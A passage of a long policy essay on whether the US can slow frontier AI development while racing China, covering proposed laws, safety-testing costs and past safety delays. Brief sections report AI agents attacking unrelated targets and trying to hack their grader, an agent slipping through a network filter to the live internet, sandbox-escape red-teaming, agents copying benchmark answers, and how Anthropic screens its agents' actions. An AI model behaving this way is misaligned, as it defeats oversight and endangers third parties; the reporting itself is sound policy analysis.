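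Under Biden, officials used the race mainly as a reason to restrict China. In 2021, a national commission on AI chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt called for tighter export controls on chip-making equipment and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. Sweeping controls on chips followed in October 2022. Some supporters of this approach also worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Amodei proposed in a 2024 essay that a group of democracies scale up AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to chips.

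Trump still treated AI as a race with China, but he revoked Biden's order on the day that DeepSeek released R1, and Sacks cited the model as proof that Trump had been right. The administration also changed its idea of victory. For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and on that definition selling chips to China can be part of the plan. But that definition also makes it harder to argue against safety rules. A month's delay to the best model could matter a great deal in a race to build AGI first, but it should matter much less in a contest for customers, who might even prefer a tested product.

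### Who gains from the argument

Transformer mainly argues that talk of an AI race with China benefits the companies that promote it. OpenAI's comments on the administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited competition with it as a reason to build data centres faster, buy more AI for the government and loosen copyright limits on training data. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while winning large defence contracts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read essay on the race in 2024 and soon afterwards launched a hedge fund that invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

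None of this makes the argument false, since a company can profit from a correct warning. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere. Krishnan agrees that critics of AI safety often reason from self-interest, and he mocks the claim that America must sell China the best Nvidia chips to beat it. But he still thinks people have to ask which rules are useful.

People on Trump's side make the same charge against the labs. Vance said in September that their requests for regulation felt "like a bit of a Trojan horse", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*, but he didn't say what hidden aim he suspected. In posts that Garekar quotes, Sacks accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer ones, and said the labs feared being sued if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. Trump asked when the leaders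 of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump and Sacks can't both be right about the same rules, since rules that bankrupt the leading labs won't protect them from competitors.

Transformer also discloses a connection. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, used to be called Open Philanthropy, and under that name it funded two of the research groups that shaped Biden's policy on China.

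Self-interest matters most where outsiders can't check a claim. Anyone can read what a bill requires, but only the developers know how many days their last round of safety tests delayed a model. They have reason to exaggerate the delay when they oppose a law and to play it down when they want to look responsible.

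## The case that there is time to spend on safety

Some of the people who know best how long safety work takes want to spend more time on it. In 2026, Amodei, Altman and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies called for slower progress. They accept that safety takes months as well as money, and they think the United States can spare some of those months. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project want to go much slower than Amodei does. Other writers deny that the United States is in a race it could lose.

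### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei saw little point in one. Models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception, so researchers would have had little to study with the extra time. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can observe. He thinks that if a slowdown gained even a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

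Two developments changed his mind. The first was that AI began to advance much faster from roughly the summer of 2026, mostly because models increasingly help to build their successors. He fears that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the models. The second was the breach at Hugging Face. By his account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the grader scoring them. The damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

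That forecast assumes that capabilities keep growing while alignment doesn't improve. He hopes that pacing will let alignment improve as quickly as capabilities, so that the danger doesn't grow in this way.

His September plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises. Banking has a precedent for this, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They may need government help to do so, because competition law restricts such agreements. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and that Altman promised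 OpenAI would do the same.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this an excellent commitment but finds that it hasn't fully worked in practice. Even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to hide, so evaluators don't get everything an employee would. These limits matter for the later steps because a company that agrees to slow down needs a way to know that its competitors are doing the same.

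### Five principles for a law

By November Amodei wanted legislation. He welcomed the White House accord, but argued that the public is at risk if even one company backs out of its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He proposed five principles:

1. Risk assessment. A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security risks each time it started to train a new frontier model or use one internally. It would also disclose serious incidents.
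2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit them, and they would judge whether its safety practices were adequate.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
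5. Pacing the frontier. The government could block the training or use of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

These measures would take very different amounts of time. Risk assessments and embedded evaluators mostly require staff and cooperation, whereas the waiting period delays research by design. Testing and capability thresholds could hold a model back indefinitely if it failed.

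Amodei thinks recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and to make the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient, and he has no objection to that. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor without any human involvement or understanding, and the successor could do the same. He wants to prevent this, and the waiting period is his way of drawing a line between the two. A company could still sell the new model and continue its research with the old one during that period, so the loss would depend on how much better the new model is at research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

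Amodei also wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies that obey it to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees with both points. But letting states exceed the minimum leaves in place the differing state laws that companies complain about.

Mowshowitz's main worry about the first two principles is that a company could satisfy them without becoming any safer. The major labs already test their models, and a developer that wanted to produce a harmless-looking risk report probably could. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate one of its own. If Mowshowitz is right, a law could impose paperwork and delay without improving safety much.

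### Slowing down without falling behind

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they couldn't.

Only the first of these reasons is about China. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. He also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or how Anthropic would find out if it weren't. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, Amodei's September essay did include a global pause as the highest of four levels of possible coordination with China, the lowest being a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons.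 But he thought an agreement to pause was "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

He would rather lengthen the lead and use some of it. TechRadar quotes him as wanting the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", to give them "breathing room" for pacing. According to InfoCom, he would stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres, better protect model weights and secret algorithms, and act more firmly against distillation. He supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would tighten export controls. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that lawmakers are negotiating to put the three bills into a defence bill that has to pass before the end of 2026.

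The columnist in The New Indian Express objects that Amodei is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States could do both if export controls delayed Chinese developers by more than safety work delayed American ones. If the delays were four months and three months, for example, the lead would grow by a month. But the American delay could come first, because a waiting period takes effect with the next model, while Chinese developers can keep using chips they already have.

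The American lead may also be too short to give Amodei the year or two he hopes to gain. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, an edited podcast episode from a careers nonprofit, the best Chinese models perform about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Using up that whole lead would still leave the United States five and a half months short of one year and seventeen and a half short of two. The remaining months would have to come from slowing China, through export controls, an agreement, or Chinese developers having weaker American models to learn from. So if that estimate of the lead is right, Amodei needs his measures against China to slow it down, not just to make the plan acceptable in Washington.

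American companies are also racing each other. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the American lead over China depends on whichever American company is ahead, so it may not change at all if Anthropic falls six weeks behind OpenAI. A law that slowed all the American companies equally would keep them in the same order but shorten the country's lead. Each company therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a law to slowing down alone, and voluntary delays are weak evidence of how much the country can slow down and still stay ahead of China.

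Amodei expects some voluntary measures to spread through competition, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that staying in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the speedup isn't worth it if the standard at the "top" is still far too low.

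### Preparing to slow down later

The employees' letter came out in July 2026, two months before Amodei's first essay. Its signatories asked governments to pace frontier development. They can see internal work that outsiders can't, and they were asking for limits on their own industry, so their view of how fast research is going deserves some weight. But working at a lab gives them no special knowledge of how Beijing would react.

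Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, respond to the letter more cautiously. They work with the Institute for Progress, a think tank that generally wants faster technological progress. They find empirical support for the claim that AI is moving quickly towards doing all of AI research. They are less sure how much this would speed up capabilities, or whether it would create severe risks, and they aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm. So they ask what the government could do now without regretting it later, and set five tests for any measure:

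- It targets only those development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research turns out to be unlikely.
- It doesn't systematically put the more cautious labs and countries at a disadvantage.
- It doesn't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

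Amodei's waiting period does fairly well on the first three tests. It applies only to research on more capable models, and customers can use the new model in the meantime. The wait would hold developers back mainly if AI proves useful in research, which is the situation it is meant to address. It does worse on the fourth test because it would bind American companies and not Chinese ones. Its result on the fifth depends on how much freedom the agency has to lengthen the wait.

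Most of the institute's own recommendations would take up officials' time and public money, but little of developers' time. They cover transparency, the government's technical ability, risk management, ways to verify agreements between countries that don't trust each other, resilience to disruption, diplomacy, and a longer lead over China. In case pacing becomes necessary, Fist and colleagues would have the government define in advance the point at which automated research becomes dangerous. Past that point, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading existing AI. They warn that this won't be possible without preparation.

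The case for preparing first is strong if a clear warning will come early enough to act on. If AI self-improvement speeds up within a few months, a government still agreeing on thresholds may act too late. Amodei thinks self-improvement has already begun, so he is less willing to wait for better evidence.

### The case for stopping first

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo described on a Lawfare podcast as following the development of AI month by month. In the project's reply to Amodei, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the proposals but says they don't go far enough. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland takes him to mean that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough.

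The project disagrees because it thinks researchers, even with AI's help, are much more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Getting the risk very low would therefore take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

This leads to an order of preference:

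1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious.
2. Use the pause to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The project sets out one such deal, Plan A, in a later scenario called *AI 2040*.
3. If the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race whatever happens, resume development, but go as slowly as possible without losing to China. Meanwhile, take steps to slow China down. The project calls this Plan B.

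Amodei starts with something close to Plan B, the project's last resort, and treats a pause as an unlikely result of diplomacy. The project wants the pause first because it thinks a pause would help diplomacy succeed.

Pausing first is risky. If China kept going during the talks, the American lead would shrink, and so might China's reason to make concessions. If American negotiators set a deadline to prevent this, China could wait for it to pass. But a government that refuses to slow down until China does may find that China takes the same position. Lifland's argument doesn't remove the risk of pausing first, but it gives a reason to accept it, since holding a few extra months in reserve does little good if they can't make the technology safe.

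A mathematical model described in The New Indian Express offers the project some support. Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute studied a race between two players in which the harm from losing control of AI could outweigh the benefit of winning. In one possible outcome, the leader pauses while the player behind sprints to catch up. That outcome ends when the player behind becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If the model is right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing might achieve more than export controls. The White House has taken a step in this direction with a hotline to China for reporting incidents, which Amodei applauds. But a model with two players and four parameters can't show how the Chinese government would behave.

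Any deal would also need verification. Amodei offered the Cold War SALT agreements, which limited nuclear missiles, as a precedent for a speed limit on self-improvement. The New Indian Express columnist replies that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether its AI is training a successor or answering questions. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which they couldn't detect from a distance. An AI agreement might also have to cover only what each side can check, such as the number of chips.

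The same difficulty affects domestic law. Amodei's fifth principle would have the government decide whether safeguards have kept up with capabilities. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that disputes over such decisions are unavoidable, and prefers a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research. A cap is at least a number, though it would slow safe research as well as dangerous research unless the law exempted some research.

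Other critics think the United States can manage without a treaty. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people assume, because Chinese developers gain so much from following closely behind American ones. This is a good answer to opponents of a delay of a few months, but a weaker one to Lifland, who is asking for years.

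Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further than Lifland. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The AI Futures Project wants to prevent such systems only until people know how to build them safely.

### The denial that there is a race

All of these positions assume that the American lead is valuable and that a slowdown might use it up. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a Lawfare article, challenges the idea of a race, which Cruz and Schumer both accept. Alexander made a related argument in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), asking who had won the race for electricity, cars or computers. Some inventors and companies became rich, but the countries that came first didn't end up ruling the others, and every developed country now has all three technologies.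 If AI is like them, a country that gets a model six months late loses only some sales and some growth.

Alexander allowed an exception for a fast takeoff, in which AI improves so quickly that whoever is slightly ahead may end up far ahead. Suppose, for example, that capability on some scale doubles every six months. A country with a six-month lead then has models twice as capable as its rival's. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to one month, the same lead amounts to six doublings, and the leader's models are 2⁶ = 64 times as capable.

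The reader who commented on Krishnan's essay pointed out that even then, the follower stays only a few months behind unless the leader blocks its progress. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. So the race has a lasting winner only if self-improvement turns a short lead into a very large advantage and the leader is able and willing to block its rival's progress.

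The best reply is that a country with far better AI might find this much easier than the United States did in the 1940s. It might be able to disable a rival's data centres with cyberattacks, without going to war. An American president might decide against this, but Americans can't count on China's leaders to do the same. Even a small chance of permanent Chinese dominance could outweigh the ordinary benefits of a few months' delay. AI also does far more of the work of building AI now than it did when Alexander wrote, so the comparison with electricity is less reassuring.

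China's behaviour is some evidence on the other side. In his 2025 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argued that the Chinese don't really believe in recursive self-improvement, because if they did they wouldn't be so relaxed about American models being one or two years ahead. He may well be right about their plans, but their beliefs are weak evidence of whether self-improvement will happen. They could also change their minds if they saw it happening in the United States.

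In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts that a lead in models means very much, but doesn't think the United States can simply stop while China continues. Bauschard argues that Amodei doesn't show how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, since manufacturing, energy, engineers, minerals and alliances matter too. AI might become powerful enough to make those unimportant, but Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control it.

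## What safety work costs in money

Amodei and his critics argue mostly about delay, but Wilson and Alexander also claimed that safety testing is cheap. That claim is now easier to check, because Anthropic disclosed much of its spending in 2026 when it filed to sell shares to the public. Wilson and Alexander's guesses about the price of testing hold up fairly well. But a training run probably costs far less than Alexander assumed, and Anthropic's total spending on safety appears to be many times what he guessed testing would cost.

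### Running the tests

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) presents the results of the 21,730 test runs that cost $40,000, according to Hugging Face. The researchers tested nine models as agents, meaning that each model worked through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The tasks came from nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. An attempt at a task cost less than $2 on average, but the price depended heavily on the model. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $75 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.40.

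Newer prices for the same leaderboard are similar. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), running one agent on eight of the benchmarks costs a median of about $800.

These benchmarks mostly measure whether agents are useful, and none of them covers cybersecurity. Tests for dangerous abilities can take longer and need more secure computers. But even if those tests cost a thousand times as much to run, they would cost $800,000 per model, a very small expense for a frontier developer.

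The $800 doesn't include anyone's pay. Setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week before Kapoor and colleagues wrote shared software for it. Someone also has to check what the agents did, because some looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. The team also had to throw out results it had spent a significant amount on, because one of its own set-ups had leaked test data to the agent. Mistakes like these matter more in a safety test, because a broken test can make a dangerous model look safe.

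There is no good public price for a human uplift study, but participants' pay alone could be substantial. Paying 100 novices $50 an hour for 40 hours each, for example, would cost $200,000. That is most of Wilson's figure of $235,000 for a full set of tests, and it excludes laboratory rent and pay for the experts who mark the results. Her figure therefore looks low for a developer that runs several such studies, though correcting it would not make testing expensive.

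### What testing organisations spend

A price per test leaves out the cost of staff, which an organisation's budget includes. METR and Apollo Research, the two outside evaluators Alexander used, together spend about $23 million a year, if his guess for Apollo is right.

The American government spends less than that. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates the current budget of CAISI, the federal testing centre, at about $15 million a year. Congress provided $10 million for 2026, and the rest is one year's share of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027.

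IFP worked out what CAISI would need in order to do everything that Trump's AI Action Plan asks of it. A limited version, able to run basic tests and write basic standards, would cost $26 million a year. The full version would cost $84 million, about the price of one F-35A fighter jet:

| Work | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running the tests | $13.7 million |
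| Sharing findings, and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Support staff, overheads, outside contracts and compute | about $32 million |

Most of this money would go to staff. IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, and by its method only about $6 million of the $84 million would go to compute. Developing tests would cost much more than running them. IFP expects a finished test to last for many years before it needs a major update, freeing staff for other work. That seems optimistic, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and Axios' testers describe tests that keep growing.

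IFP wants more money for CAISI, and in August 2026 it repeated its request for at least $84 million. It took advice from leading evaluation organisations, which might gain from a larger government programme. But the request isn't large by British standards. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it put as large a share of its government's budget into AI testing as Britain does.

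A single government centre can test models from every American developer, and Chinese models too. Taxpayers pay for it, so the money doesn't come out of any company's research budget. But companies may lose some staff to it. IFP says CAISI would have to pay its senior researchers more than the normal civil service maximum to compete with industry.

### What a training run costs

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post. The disclosure gives outsiders a way to estimate the price of a training run. Biden's executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations, so it would not have covered most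 of these models.

Anthropic hasn't put a price on these runs, so what follows is only an illustration. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations a second in a low-precision format called 8-bit, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by a research group that tracks the industry. In the more precise 16-bit format it is half as fast. Chips also spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that a run gets 40% of the maximum:

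1,979 trillion ÷ 2 × 0.4 ≈ 396 trillion operations a second

396 trillion × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour

10^26 ÷ (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour for the equivalent of an H100, with a likely range of $1.50 to $2.50. Across that range, the run would cost $105 million to $175 million. Training in 8-bit could halve the cost. A model that took a fifth as many operations to train would cost about $28 million.

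The training costs Wilson used are of the same order of magnitude. Her $235,000 set of tests would add 0.17% to the cost of a $140 million run, close to what she calculated in 2024. The forecast she cited, that runs would cost $1 billion by 2027, doesn't fit most of the 2026 Claude models, though the largest run at any company may well cost more than $140 million.

Alexander's figure of $25 billion for GPT-6 is much harder to believe as the cost of one run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on all its cloud computing in 2025, including the computing it used to serve customers. OpenAI's budget has grown since then, but a single run seems unlikely to have cost more than all the computing the company rented that year.

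The final run is also a small part of the cost of producing a better model. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware). Even ten final runs at $140 million each would have used less than a quarter of that. The rest presumably went to experiments, smaller models and the staff's own use of Claude.

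Kaplan's post helps explain why experiments are worth so much. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, but their scores on an index of capability rose from 130 to 133 and 140. Kaplan says large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes, raised capabilities without changing the pretraining loss. A company can therefore spend heavily on improving its models without enlarging the pretraining run.

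### Choosing what to compare testing with

A testing bill can look large or trivial depending on the comparison. The table uses the $25 million that Alexander allowed for a year of testing. The figures for Anthropic's total spending and all its computing come from Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, a Reuters report on the company's prospectus. The research figure comes from Epoch AI, which took it from earlier press reports. It may be too low, because those reports also understated the company's total spending.

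| Compared with | Amount | $25 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 10^26 operations (the illustration above) | $140 million | 18% |
| Anthropic's computing for research and training, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 0.6% |
| All Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, 2025 | $7.33 billion | 0.3% |
| Anthropic's total operating expenses, 2025 | $12.65 billion | 0.2% |
| Alexander's low guess for training GPT-6 | $25 billion | 0.1% |

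The 18% is how much a year of testing would add to the cost of a company's only model. It is too high for Anthropic, because a year's testing covers every model the company releases in that year. IT之家 mentions four recent ones: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. If the $25 million were split equally among them and each took the full 10^26 operations, testing would add about 4.5% to the cost of each run. The percentage would be higher for smaller runs.

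This comparison still applies to a newcomer that can afford one large run and little else. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a $25 million testing programme would be about 6% of its annual spending. That would be a significant expense for an American company of the same size, which is a reason to exempt smaller developers or have the government do the tests.

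Research spending matters more for the race with China, because a dollar spent on testing could have paid for an experiment that improved the next model. Testing could have diverted at most about 0.6% of Anthropic's research spending in 2025.

A company's total spending is the best guide to whether it can afford the tests, and Anthropic clearly can. After talking to people at AI labs, Alexander estimated that the tests would cost $250 million. Even that would have been 2% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025, although it is more than the cost of a $140 million training run.

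Alexander's 0.1% is about right as a share of a large company's annual budget, but far too low as a share of the cost of a typical training run. His conclusion that the leading developers can easily pay for testing still holds. But the 0.1% doesn't show that testing is cheap for anyone who trains a frontier model, because a small developer could buy the same run without having Anthropic's budget.

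### The rest of the safety bill

Anthropic didn't disclose how much it spends on safety research in its draft prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company acknowledged in the prospectus that this research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Reuters). The share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself.

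Applying the 6% to Tom's Hardware's estimate of $5.93 billion gives about $356 million in six months, or roughly $710 million a year, which is 28 times Alexander's $25 million for testing. This is a rough figure because one week may not be typical and the $5.93 billion includes internal use that Anthropic may not count as research. It could also be too low, because Anthropic classified work that helped safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work. Anthropic also warned that computing power is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

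Even this larger bill would only slightly reduce the American advantage in compute. If every American developer gave 6% of its research compute to safety and Chinese developers gave none, the advantage would fall from Alexander's figure of tenfold to 9.4-fold. Anthropic already spends this much by choice. A law requiring the same of other companies might make them spend more than they do now, but outsiders can't tell without comparable figures from them.

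**Safeguards.** Filters that screen customers' requests run for as long as people use the model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, gives an invented example of a company's compute report, in which safeguard filters take 4% of the total. At that share, filters would have cost Anthropic about $360 million of the $8.95 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The real share could be much higher or lower.

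Anthropic also monitors its own agents. About 30,000 of them were running on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and software screened every action before they took it. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or a little over 20,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. A small team could probably handle that many, so the automatic screening is likely to be most of the expense.

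**Staff.** In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated in March that everyone working on safety at the leading AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. This is a columnist's rough count, and it depends on which jobs count as safety work. For comparison, Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

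A company that moves researchers from capabilities to safety loses the capabilities work they would have done, but it doesn't have to pay anyone more. Suppose Anthropic moved 100 people, about 2% of its staff, who each cost $1 million a year in salary and shares. It would be shifting $100 million a year to safety, four times Alexander's testing bill. If the 100 people included some of its best researchers, the lost work could be worth far more than $100 million.

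Anthropic plans to bring in embedded evaluators from several outside organisations, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Ten evaluators would cost $3.5 million a year at $350,000 each, the figure IFP assumes for government experts. Industry pay might double or triple that, but the cost would still be minor.

Delaying the release of a finished model can cost far more than testing it. Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. If a new model would have raised that by 5%, a 30-day delay would cost about $280 million in sales, eleven times Alexander's figure for a year of testing. The loss would be smaller if customers bought the old model in the meantime, and larger if they left for a competitor.

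Delaying research needn't cost so much, because the chips can serve customers in the meantime. Anthropic has said that its customers want more computing power than it can supply. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.29 billion from customers and spent $2.38 billion on serving them, or almost $7 of revenue for every dollar spent. Chips freed by a research delay would earn less than that, since the company would probably have to lower its prices to fill the extra capacity, but they could still bring in money.

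Larsen and Dean want to use this to slow AI down. In their example, a company would cut capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raise the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The company might well make more money, at least until its models fell behind those of competitors that hadn't made the same change. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year.

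## How much time safety measures take

The delays AI companies have accepted for safety reasons range from 11 days to about seven months, all shorter than the year Larsen and Dean hope to gain. Research continued during most of these delays.

A safety measure can delay three different things:

- A release delay keeps a finished model from customers, but not from the company's own staff.
- A training delay postpones or interrupts the run that produces a model. The model arrives late, though researchers can go on experimenting with older ones.
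- A research delay slows the invention of better models, for example by keeping the newest model away from the researchers who would use it. It can push back every later model.

Anthropic had accepted three delays by the end of November 2026. One was a six-week delay to pretraining its next model. Amodei described the other two in his second essay on pacing. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters for dangerous requests weren't yet good enough, and it had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while testing continued. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his statements about both but describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release, although Anthropic hadn't begun pretraining that model.

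### The delays so far

| What the company delayed | Stage | Length | Stated reason | Whose word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023 | Release | About 7 months | Testing and alignment | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos, February to June 2026 | Release | About 4 months | Its ability to hack | Amodei |
| OpenAI's most capable models, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training, testing and some internal use | 11 days | A model had reached the internet | OpenAI |
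| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining | At least 6 weeks | Security and alignment | Amodei and Anthropic's share prospectus |
| Use of each new Anthropic frontier model to build its successors | Research | 14 days per model | An experiment in pacing | Amodei |

**GPT-4.** OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. It said it had spent six months aligning the model, partly using lessons from adversarial testing. It's hard to say how much of this time was a delay for safety, because the same work made GPT-4 a better product. Some customers also had the model before the release. Microsoft confirmed that day that its Bing chatbot had been running on a version of GPT-4 for about five weeks.

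**Claude Mythos.** Mythos is a clearer case because Anthropic held back a finished model over what it could do. In October 2026 Amodei wrote on X that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting, according to Tech Trenches, a programmer's blog critical of Anthropic. He was presumably thinking of rivals who could release comparable models in the meantime. Anthropic's research would have been delayed by much less than four months if its own staff were using Mythos. The administration's ban on two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, kept them from customers for another couple of weeks in June.

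OpenAI has paused training at least twice. The first pause followed the breach at Hugging Face, and ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported it on 18 August. The second followed an incident on 20 September. India.com's *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that, during a training run, OpenAI asked an agent to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet.

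OpenAI stopped that run for good. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The pause also delayed research, because researchers lose a lot of help when their best model can't run code.

During the pause, the company tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's own figure of 11 days for the pause. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow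 down AI on its own* (2026) says "a few weeks", but 11 days fits OpenAI's dates.

The pause did not stop OpenAI from releasing models. It announced the suspension on 25 September and four days later released a new model, which it rated "critical" for cybersecurity, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026). It may have held back another model that week. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns.

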